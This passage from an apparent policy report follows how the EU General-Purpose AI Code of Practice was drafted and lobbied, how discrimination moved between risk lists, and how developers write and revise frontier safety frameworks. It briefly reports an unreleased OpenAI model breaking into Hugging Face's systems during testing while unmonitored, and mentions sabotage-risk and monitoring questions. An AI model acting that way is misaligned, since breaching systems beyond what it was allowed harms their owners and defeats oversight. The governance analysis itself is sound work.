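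The experts wrote the text and led four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess severe or "systemic" risks, how to reduce them by technical means and how companies should govern them internally. Almost a thousand participants joined the plenary, the body to which all the working groups belonged. They included model developers (which the EU calls providers), companies that build products on those models, rights holders, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

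| Date | Step | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites people to take part; an early consultation draws 427 submissions | Until September |
| 30 September 2024 | The plenary meets online for the first time | |
| 23 October 2024 | The chairs hold their first workshop with model providers | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 14 days |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 27 days, over Christmas and New Year |
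| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 19 days |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | |

The consultation on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was impressive in design. The organiser consulted people before there was any text and then published three drafts. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs also printed open questions beside the provisions, such as which criteria make a risk systemic and how the code should deal with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Specific questions like these are much easier to answer usefully than a general request for views.

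The main weakness was the lack of time. Participants sent 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs published their second draft three weeks after the deadline for comments. They openly warned that they might not yet have addressed passages that had not changed, and that they might later remove suggestions they had adopted. Respondents therefore couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected their suggestions.

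The Commission also kept the replies confidential. It told respondents so in the survey form on the first draft, which appears in the published response of the app industry group ACT (2024). Outsiders can see what an organisation asked for only if it published its own reply or someone leaked it.

### Following discrimination through the drafts

Enough of these replies are public to follow one provision, on discrimination, from beginning to end. It belonged to the list of risks that every signatory with a very capable model would have to look for. The later steps depended on this list, because a company analyses the risks it has identified, tests for them, reduces them and has outsiders check the work. A risk that is not on the list is likely to be left out of all these steps.

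Under the first draft, signatories would treat six things as systemic risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies".

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, asked the chairs to widen the sixth. In its reply to the first draft, CDT (2024) argued against the words "large-scale" because they could lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom anti-discrimination law exists to protect. It also wanted to remove "illegal", since it is unclear how existing law applies to this technology. Consultation is useful for raising points like the first, because an engineer might well see "large-scale" as a harmless way to focus on serious problems.

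The chairs kept both words in the second draft. They added examples, such as the use of a model in automated decisions about large numbers of people, and excluded deliberate misuse and lawful free expression. They also wrote a separate list of additional risks for companies to consider, including privacy violations and AI-generated sexual abuse images. Corporate Europe Observatory sees this split as the point where the text began to weaken. That seems a little unfair, because under the first draft companies "may" look at privacy and other further risks, whereas under the second they would commit to considering them.

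But lobbyists could also try to move risks to the second, optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. Both companies used identical wording to argue for moving large-scale, illegal discrimination to the optional list. The investigators concluded that the companies had coordinated. The companies might also have copied the wording from a shared source such as a trade association, although that would also be a form of coordination.

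In the third draft, discrimination was now on the optional list, titled "other types of risk for potential consideration". A company had to deal with it only if the company itself judged the risk to be reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

A legal argument supported this. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Weaker models can also discriminate, so on a strict reading discrimination is not specific to the most capable ones. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this interpretation too narrow, noting that the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks.

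I think the strict reading is defensible, but it can't be the whole explanation.

The definition was the same in December, when the chairs cited "specific to high-impact capabilities" as one of the considerations behind their list and still included discrimination. By March they had reached a different conclusion from the same words. The lobbying, legal advice from the AI Office, or unpublished comments may have persuaded them.

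The change prompted a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and The Future Society among the signatories. They objected that the third draft had moved fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images into a voluntary appendix. In their view, this replaced a process of investigating risks with one in which companies chose which risks to look at.

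The signatories also answered the arguments for the change. One argument was that the code should build on the safety frameworks many companies already had, so that it would be easy to comply with. The signatories replied that almost none of these frameworks seriously addressed human rights. This is a strong reply, because a code copied from existing policies would have the same omissions.

Another argument was that discrimination arises mainly when someone builds a product on a model, such as a tool for sorting job applications, so the product's maker should deal with it. This has some merit, since the model's developer often doesn't know how customers will use it. But the signatories noted that training and fine-tuning also affect these risks, and that product makers depend on the developer for information. Under the third draft, a developer could argue that it had nothing to share about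 a risk it had not selected.

The final text of July 2025 partly restored what the signatories had lost. The four systemic risks that the code specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, but companies that sign the code must consider risks to fundamental rights, among other types, when they look for further systemic risks.

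| Draft | Position of discrimination | Who had reason to be pleased |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks | Rights groups, with reservations about the wording |
| Second, December 2024 | One of five systemic risks, with the same limits and some new exclusions | Nobody entirely |
| Third, March 2025 | Optional | Google and Microsoft |
| Final, July 2025 | Not a specified risk, but within a type that companies must consider | Mostly the large companies, with something for rights groups |

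Google and Microsoft got most of what they asked for on this point, while CDT ended up with less than the first draft had offered before it commented. Smaller companies that build products on other firms' models probably lost too, because they have to do more of the work of finding discrimination. Researchers worried about catastrophic risks did well, since weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control stayed on the main list throughout.

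### Who had access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation at the end of April 2025, before the final text came out. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymous, and read leaked lobby papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so they were hardly neutral, but many of their findings are specific enough to check.

Their main finding was that model providers could talk to the chairs in dedicated workshops, which were closed to about 350 other organisations. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The other organisations took part through working group meetings and crowded plenaries, where they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them. The organisers normally considered the ten most popular questions. According to Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, there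 was no chat, and people could react to speakers only with emojis. Some participants could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document they wanted to speak about.

Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never received one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with everyone, but the investigators' sources said participants did not get them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible, which makes the workshop closer to informing the groups than to consulting them.

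Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the accusation, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers had dedicated workshops as well as a place in the plenary.

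The better defence of giving providers separate access to the chairs is that providers, whom the Commission called "the main addressees of the Code", would have to carry out its measures. A chair who wants to know whether a proposed test is feasible has to ask the people who would run it, and they may not answer candidly in front of a thousand others. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers, which was numerically true in a plenary of that size. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act had not required the organisers to include civil society.

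Organisations with access to the process did not always get what they wanted either. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, was on the list for the provider workshops, but still complained in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft kept two of the most problematic categories of risk while reducing transparency, to the disadvantage of smaller organisations.

The workshops gave the largest companies an advantage, but the code being voluntary gave them a bigger one, because the Commission would look as if it had failed if they refused to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the code would be "a joke". In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that officials had let companies use the threat of not signing by making signatures the measure of success. They also reported that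 a few US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, which had signed the letter to Virkkunen.

If they are right, civil society was consulted while the largest developers came close to sharing the decision. Equal speaking time would not have changed this. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission could adopt the code without the companies' signatures, since the companies would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. That would have removed much of the companies' leverage, but it would also have meant a public fight with companies that had the US government's support. The US Mission to the EU had already sent the Commission a letter criticising the code.

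### The complaint about the consultants

The investigators also examined the consortium that the AI Office had hired to help run the process. Its members were two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model providers. The think tank's paying members included the largest technology companies.

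According to insiders, the consortium mostly organised meetings and communications. It also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, who had three weeks to read hundreds of submissions and may have seen some only in summary. There is no public evidence that the consultants slanted any summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be problematic from a democratic point of view.

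In May 2025, the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). No decision appears to be public. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries about AI, none of which concerns the consultants.

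The three cases are easy to confuse because one of them does concern the code. The Ombudsman opened that case on 19 February 2026 after a complaint from a Member of the European Parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The question is whether the code contains exemptions from the AI Act's requirement to record energy consumption.

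### Was the result worth having?

Many companies thought the drafters had listened too much to civil society. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and did not sign the final version. Google said it would sign but warned that the EU's rules could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. In early July 2025, the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act and the code.

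Both sides have reasons to complain whatever a text contains, so complaints from both don't show that it is about right. The way a particular provision changed over time is better evidence, and the changes on discrimination went mostly in one direction.

The international affairs institute Chatham House took a more favourable view of the code overall in *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). It acknowledged the complaints about privileged access and added that the speed and technical difficulty of the drafting had kept some people out. It still judged that the code would be valuable, because it clarified what the AI Act required and gave other governments an example of how to make decisions about AI with many participants. It also saw the willingness of most large companies to sign as an indication that European rules still had influence.

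The first of these points is persuasive. Developers needed to know what the law required of them, and a flawed code is probably more useful for this than no code. The signatures are weaker evidence, since companies would also sign a code they had managed to weaken. Chatham House seems to have recognised that the process left difficult questions open. It asked the AI Office to support a public report on how to keep an inclusive consultation from becoming overcrowded, which meetings to close and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies.

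The EU's process also deserves some credit for being open enough to criticize. The chairs published both lists, so campaigners could show that discrimination had moved from one to the other. Nobody can make a similar complaint about the UK paper, but that is not evidence that its drafters treated everyone more fairly.

### Signs that a consultation had influence

An outsider who wants to know whether a consultation made a difference can look for the following:

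- The organiser published a draft while the main choices were still open, so that readers can compare it with the final text.
- A change of substance matches a request in somebody's published reply, and the organiser had not already planned to make it.
- The organiser explained why it rejected the most important requests, as well as thanking people for the ones it accepted.
- At least one change was unwelcome to the organiser or to the participants with the best access.
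- Everyone received new versions of the text at the same time, and there are public minutes of any separate meetings.

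## Writing a company policy with guidance in hand

Guidance on safety policies makes a difference only if somebody inside a company uses it. The company usually already tests its models, restricts access to their weights and has some way of deciding on a release, even if nobody has written it all down. The policy writer goes through the guidance item by item, compares each practice with what the company does, and decides whether to adopt, adapt or omit it. The company then has to publish the policy and assign somebody to carry it out.

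An imaginary developer might handle four practices from the UK paper like this:

| UK practice | What the company does now | Decision | What it publishes | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators enough time and a version without safeguards | Outsiders test the finished product for a few days | Adopt | A minimum testing period and the kind of access | Head of testing |
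| Set thresholds that several observers would apply in the same way | Staff discuss test results case by case | Adopt for cyber attacks, adapt for biology | The cyber test and its pass mark; for biology, the kinds of evidence it will weigh | Chief scientist |
| Prepare to pause training | Nothing | Adopt | Who can order a pause and how customers would hear about it | Chief executive, with the board |
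| Watermark AI-generated material | Nothing, because it sells only a coding model | Leave out | The reason, and a date for reconsidering | Head of policy |

A hurried writer is most likely to go wrong on outside testing. The company already pays outsiders to test its models, so the writer could easily record the practice as done. But the UK advice is much more specific about the time and access testers should get, and a writer who compares only headings will miss this. The writer also has to check which practices depend on each other.

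Staff also have to be able to keep the promise. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that a short deadline leads to rushed tests. That argument is reasonable, but the episode also shows that companies have an incentive to make vague promises, because nobody could have found a breach if Anthropic had promised only to test its models "regularly".

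### Explaining what the company changed or left out

When a company leaves a practice out of its policy, giving no reason is easier, but a stated reason saves readers from guessing and lets outside experts dispute it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law and the EU code, gives some reasons. For example, OpenAI explains that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

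OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is an example of adapting a practice. Persuasion was one of four risk areas in its first framework, according to the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison. That April, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The EU code then made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks, and the subject returned in OpenAI's governance framework. But OpenAI describes its approach there as "exploratory", sets no risk tiers for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The code probably led OpenAI to cover manipulation again, but OpenAI does not treat it the way it treats biological threats.

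A third option is to recommend a practice to everyone without promising to follow it, as Anthropic does. In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. It writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful developer that paused alone might leave the lead to careless ones.

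The two columns differ most where the risks are greatest. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and test its safeguards harder. Publishing both is more candid than making a promise the company doesn't expect to keep. However, every developer can use the same argument about its competitors, and a reader who skims the table could easily mistake the recommendations for commitments.

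### Giving somebody the job

UK officials had suggested board approval for key decisions and named individuals responsible for them. Anthropic gives much of this work to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources and interprets unclear wording in it. The officer and the chief executive also approve the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

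Giving one officer so much power makes it clear whom to ask, but it also means that the same person interprets the rules, applies them and hears complaints that the company has broken them. Anthropic has partly dealt with this problem. Staff can take a complaint to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

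OpenAI divides the work on its governance framework among more people. Its Safety Advisory Group and several executives can propose changes, while its legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Important changes go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for following the EU code. This arrangement makes sense for a compliance document. But lawyers who notice changes in the law may still miss that a threshold no longer makes technical sense, so the technical staff who can propose changes need to do so.

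### The replies of October 2023

Seven companies did an early version of this exercise when they replied to the UK government's nine headings. They probably had little more than the headings to work from, because the government published its detailed paper on the same day as the replies. From the headings alone, a company could learn which subjects to address but not what a good answer would contain.

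Anthropic had an advantage because it had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy five weeks earlier. It answered heading by heading, and under "responsible capability scaling" it pointed to that policy and summarised its safety levels. A model at the first level, such as a chess program, poses no meaningful risk of catastrophe. Second-level models show early signs of dangerous abilities, but the information they give is too unreliable to be useful, or no better than what a search engine provides. Anthropic placed its own models at this level. A third-level model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic left the fourth level undefined because it was too far from existing systems.

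Anthropic's policy matches the UK's list of practices fairly well. Its levels act as thresholds, each level has its own safety standards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't meet them. The main difference is scope. UK officials gave fraud as an example of a risk that a threshold might limit, while Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes in which a model directly causes large-scale devastation. A company could therefore have a complete scaling policy in Anthropic's sense that doesn't mention fraud.

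Companies can also read a heading differently from the officials who wrote it. The UK government used "data input controls and audits" to mean finding and removing training data likely to make a model more dangerous. The heading contains no reference to training or danger, and Anthropic interpreted it differently. A policy writer can avoid this confusion by stating at the top of each answer what the company understands the heading to mean.

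None of the other six companies had published a safety framework, though some described frameworks that were still in preparation. OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December, less than eight weeks after the replies. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement of the Seoul commitments. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took longer. Readers can't check much in a description of an unfinished framework, but announcing one publicly makes it embarrassing for a company to drop.

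UK officials had advised companies in their guidance to assess the risk that remains after mitigations. OpenAI did this in its first framework, which allowed the release of a model only if its "post-mitigation" score was medium or below. The similarity doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from the UK, since it was presumably already working on the framework when the guidance came out. The guidance was more likely to influence companies on subjects where they had no policy yet.

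### METR's nine common elements

Policy writers had one published framework to look at in 2023 and twelve by 2025. METR compared the twelve, starting in August 2024 with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It found nine elements that those three shared. In March 2025 it looked for the same elements in nine newer policies, and it updated the results that December.

| Element | What METR looks for | March 2025 (of 12) | December 2025 (of 12) |
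|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures to stop unauthorised people getting the weights | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures to prevent misuse of a model's dangerous abilities | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment not to deploy without adequate mitigations | 8 | 9 |
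| Conditions for halting development | A commitment to stop development without adequate mitigations | 7 | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | An intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate them | 7 | 7 |
| Evaluation frequency | When and how often the company tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Intended oversight from inside and outside the company | 10 | 12 |
| Updating the policy | An intention to revise it, and a process for doing so | 12 | 12 |

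The policies vary in how many of the nine elements they include. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. Amazon's lacks only conditions for halting development. Cohere's has four, partly because it focuses mainly on risks to the company's business customers.

The counts also hide large differences in strength. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, but xAI says only that it "may utilize" them. METR also credits Magic for levels that Magic calls "illustrative". Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, a model that merely matched a competitor's would not cross them, however dangerous both were. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem because that baseline stays the same when competitors release better models. A policy writer will learn much more from the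 policy extracts that METR prints under each element than from the totals.

Capability elicitation is the least common element, which is worrying because thresholds and safeguards depend on it. A model often does worse in a quick test than it does for a skilled user. Testers can narrow this gap by letting the model reason step by step, or by taking its best answer from several attempts. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques like these.

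If a company applies a safeguard only to models it considers dangerous, one bad estimate can leave a dangerous model without that safeguard. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

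### Example drafts and industry reports

METR also offers something closer to a template, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. The August version drew mainly on the EU code and secondarily on the common elements, and the November version added California's law. METR marked which passages came from the code, which from the California law and which from neither, so a writer can see what a rule requires and what METR added.

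Some of the draft is specific enough to use almost unchanged. For cyber attacks, METR suggested a threshold of succeeding half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Two people watching the same tests could agree on whether a model had met this threshold. The November version also lists events that should prompt a quick test, including every doubling of effective compute (a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods) and any decision to give the model new tools. Other parts are blank, such as the company's justification for choosing these events.

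METR gave up its copyright in the draft, so any company can copy it. It also warned in November that it did not believe the draft was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. On its *Published company policies* page, METR calls its example drafts "illustrative only" and offers to help developers who are considering a policy. These warnings are sensible, but they won't appear in the policy of a company that copies the text.

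The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, publishes technical reports on putting these frameworks into practice. OpenAI names the Forum among the groups whose feedback it may use when assessing severe risks. The developers' shared advice is useful, but they will have to meet the standards they describe, which gives them a reason to prefer ones they already meet.

### When a description becomes a template

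Guidance and company policies have shaped each other. Anthropic turned METR's idea into a policy, and the UK government then recommended the approach to other companies. After OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks, METR listed what the three companies' policies had in common. It used the list to describe the next nine policies and then to help write an example policy for companies that had none.

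Companies acknowledge some of this influence. OpenAI writes that its approach draws on METR's original proposal and on "industry best practices". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins with the core components of "such Frameworks", as if they were already a familiar type of document. Anthropic has said it wanted its policy to be an example for others. These statements don't prove that a particular company copied METR's list, since the Seoul commitments also include several of the same items.

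The loop helps a small developer write a decent policy without employing a team of specialists, and it helps readers find the same subjects in each document. The list becomes a problem when a writer treats it as a definition of what is normal. All twelve companies have deployment mitigations, accountability and a process for updates. A policy with only these three elements would commit a company to using some safeguards, putting somebody in charge and revising the text from time to time. It would have no threshold and no condition under which the company would stop, yet the company could truthfully say that its policy had every element its competitors' policies all share.

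A list based on existing policies also leaves out whatever the first few companies left out. The nine elements include neither Nate Soares's independent panel of actuaries nor protection against discrimination. Counting how many companies have adopted these ideas can't help a writer decide whether they are good, because the count for an untried idea is zero whether it is good or bad.

METR's counts are some evidence against the worry. Between March and December 2025, four of the nine went up and none went down, so companies were adding elements rather than falling back to the minimum. But the counts wouldn't change if a company kept an element but weakened it. METR based its December entry for Anthropic on version 2.2 of its policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay development in limited circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable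 model. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing. METR could reasonably still credit Anthropic with conditions for halting development in a future edition, although those conditions are now much narrower.

The wording of the rules could also matter. California's law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which could encourage them to look at what other companies do. Companies that sign the EU code commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code, as quoted by METR, defines as going beyond best practice. The EU's wording protects better against a low common standard, provided that someone is willing to tell a company that matching its competitors is not enough.

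### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have capability thresholds for help with biological weapons. The lower thresholds are the most useful to compare because they concern people who could not make such a weapon on their own.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
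| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Compared with what | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What the help leads to | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

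Two of the three companies have changed their frameworks since METR's December comparison. Anthropic's thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons, and the lower one now requires the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold used to cover help to moderately resourced state programmes. It now covers a model that could stand in for a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, and so let a well-funded team develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The baseline is a world that has only the AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern".

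Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. The update added a new type of threshold in some areas, called a Tracked Capability Level. The company announced this in a new section of its old post about version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, notes that this was the company's only update without a press release, so outsiders could easily have missed it.

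OpenAI has not changed its wording, which it repeated in its governance framework, but it may do so soon. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because, as Constantin reports, the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

Suppose a developer runs a trial with a harmless substitute for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Novices succeed 30% of the time with the model and 20% of the time with ordinary internet access (both figures are invented). If two independent experts saw all the results, would they agree on whether the model had crossed each threshold?

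Under OpenAI's wording, the experts would first notice that the trial used the wrong comparison. Today's internet includes other AI models, so novices limited to the tools of 2021 would probably have done worse than 20%. The experts should agree on that, but they could still disagree about the word "meaningful" and about whether success in one procedure shows that a novice could complete all the others.

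Anthropic's wording is less specific, so the experts would have to choose the comparison themselves. An earlier Anthropic passage, which METR quoted in March 2025, had enough detail to design a trial from. It compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for attackers with funding, up to a year to work and no specialist expertise. The experts would also have to decide whether the novices could deploy a weapon and whether it could cause a catastrophe, since the trial tested neither.

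Google DeepMind's wording requires an estimate of expected harm, which no laboratory trial can supply. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a model raises its chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The additional expected harm is 0.0002 × 100,000, or 20 deaths. One expert might think the model has crossed the threshold because it makes a severe event more likely, while another might think that 20 expected deaths is not harm "at severe scale". Both readings are reasonable, and whether the model crosses the threshold also depends on which reference scenarios Google DeepMind chooses.

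The experts would probably agree about extreme cases, such as a model that only repeats textbooks or one that guides a beginner through every step. They might well disagree about the cases in between, where a company most needs the threshold. In practice they would know less than this example assumes, since companies don't publish sensitive results. None of the three thresholds is precise enough to meet the UK government's 2023 standard of agreement between observers.

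Companies have a serious reason for this vagueness. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. A precise test may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and the company would then have to follow it or break its own policy. Anthropic also acknowledges a drawback, which is that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's", and it thinks third parties should eventually decide whether a developer's case is good enough. OpenAI relies on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which is honest but almost impossible for an outsider to repeat.

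A company can avoid some of the disagreement by acting before it is sure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after early tests of its upcoming model Astra, it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber attacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI did not conclude that the model had reached that level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model even though it judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

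This approach would also help the two experts, who might never agree that the model in the trial had crossed a threshold but could probably agree that the trial had not ruled it out. But as models improve, companies will be able to rule out less and less, and the argument will move to whether their safeguards are good enough. The policies are even less precise about that. An outside commentary on OpenAI's current policy, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general direction of its safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

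## Revising guidance as risks and practice change

When the UK government published its guidance in October 2023, officials called it a snapshot and expected to update it, but they do not appear to have issued a second edition. The job of updating it passed to the AI Safety Institute, which the government founded the following month and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute organised a conference on safety frameworks, published a paper on them and then concentrated on separate documents about particular technical problems, rather than rewriting the guidance's nine processes.

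The original list was quickly becoming outdated. In 2025 several developers added sections to their frameworks on harmful manipulation, on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and on models that copy themselves and adapt without human help, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The frameworks also differed on how large a buffer to leave below a threshold, and on whether a company might have to delete a dangerous model's weights or only pause its development.

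### An invitation-only conference

The institute and GovAI organised the conference for 21 and 22 November 2024 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Six months earlier in Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February. The organisers planned for about 100 people and asked them to send in papers beforehand.

The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), a call for submissions, lists twelve topics. Some reopened questions that critics had raised about the 2023 guidance. The organisers asked whether thresholds should depend only on a model's capabilities, which Stilgoe had doubted. They also asked "Who should set thresholds and why?", which was close to Soares's complaint. These were good questions, but the organisers planned the event mainly for the companies that already set the thresholds.

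Outsiders know this because somebody made a freedom of information request the day after the announcement. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), the main audience was staff at the signatory companies who were putting the commitments into practice, and the secondary audience was specialist researchers, such as experts in risk modelling. The requester wrote back that many researchers fitted this description and asked how the organisers would choose between them. Officials replied in the department's *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) that they looked for a record of high-quality work on the conference topics and hands-on technical experience.

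They also listed more than forty organisations, which they mislabelled in the reply as signatories to the commitments. These were apparently the organisations whose researchers they had invited. Most were universities, technical research groups or public bodies, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has decades of experience in deciding how much risk is acceptable. A small share were civil society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and the Centre for Democracy and Technology. The three organisations that had coordinated the letter about the Bletchley summit were not on the list.

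A trade union would have had trouble meeting the criterion of relevant technical work. It would probably also have had to pay for its own flights, since the department expected to help only a few researchers with their costs. Choosing participants this way is reasonable for a discussion of how to test a model, but less so for a discussion of who should set the thresholds, which isn't a technical question.

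Still, the government disclosed more about who was invited to this conference than about who helped with the 2023 guidance. The organisers also planned to publish most submissions as proceedings. The AI Security Institute's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, has no entry for the proceedings, though the organisers may have published them elsewhere.

### The 2025 paper

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), the closest thing to a second edition, came out on 5 February 2025, just before the companies' deadline. The 38-page paper summarises current thinking on how to write an effective framework, and the institute lists it among its own publications.

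Despite its similar title, the paper is much narrower than the 2023 guidance. It covers frameworks for severe risks, which officials had treated mainly under responsible capability scaling, one of the nine processes. Buhl and colleagues divided the subject into three core areas: identifying and assessing risk, mitigating it, and governance. This made governance much more prominent than in 2023, when internal accountability was the last of seven practices under capability scaling. Some subjects from the 2023 guidance, such as watermarking, don't fit naturally into any of the three areas.

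The paper also has a more modest status than the menu of practices that officials had offered companies. Buhl and colleagues offered an overview of work so far and "a starting point for further discussion and innovation". Three named researchers can describe an unsettled field more freely than a government can, since nobody will mistake their opinion for a rule, but companies can also ignore them more easily.

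The paper was probably too late to influence the first wave of frameworks. METR was already comparing twelve policies in March, so most of the new ones must have been nearly finished when the paper appeared. It could still have helped with later revisions.

### From one menu to many manuals

After this, the institute mostly published guidance and research on individual problems. Its work since 2025 covers several subjects from the original menu in more depth.

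| Subject in the 2023 guidance | Later work by the AI Security Institute | Date |
|---|---|---|
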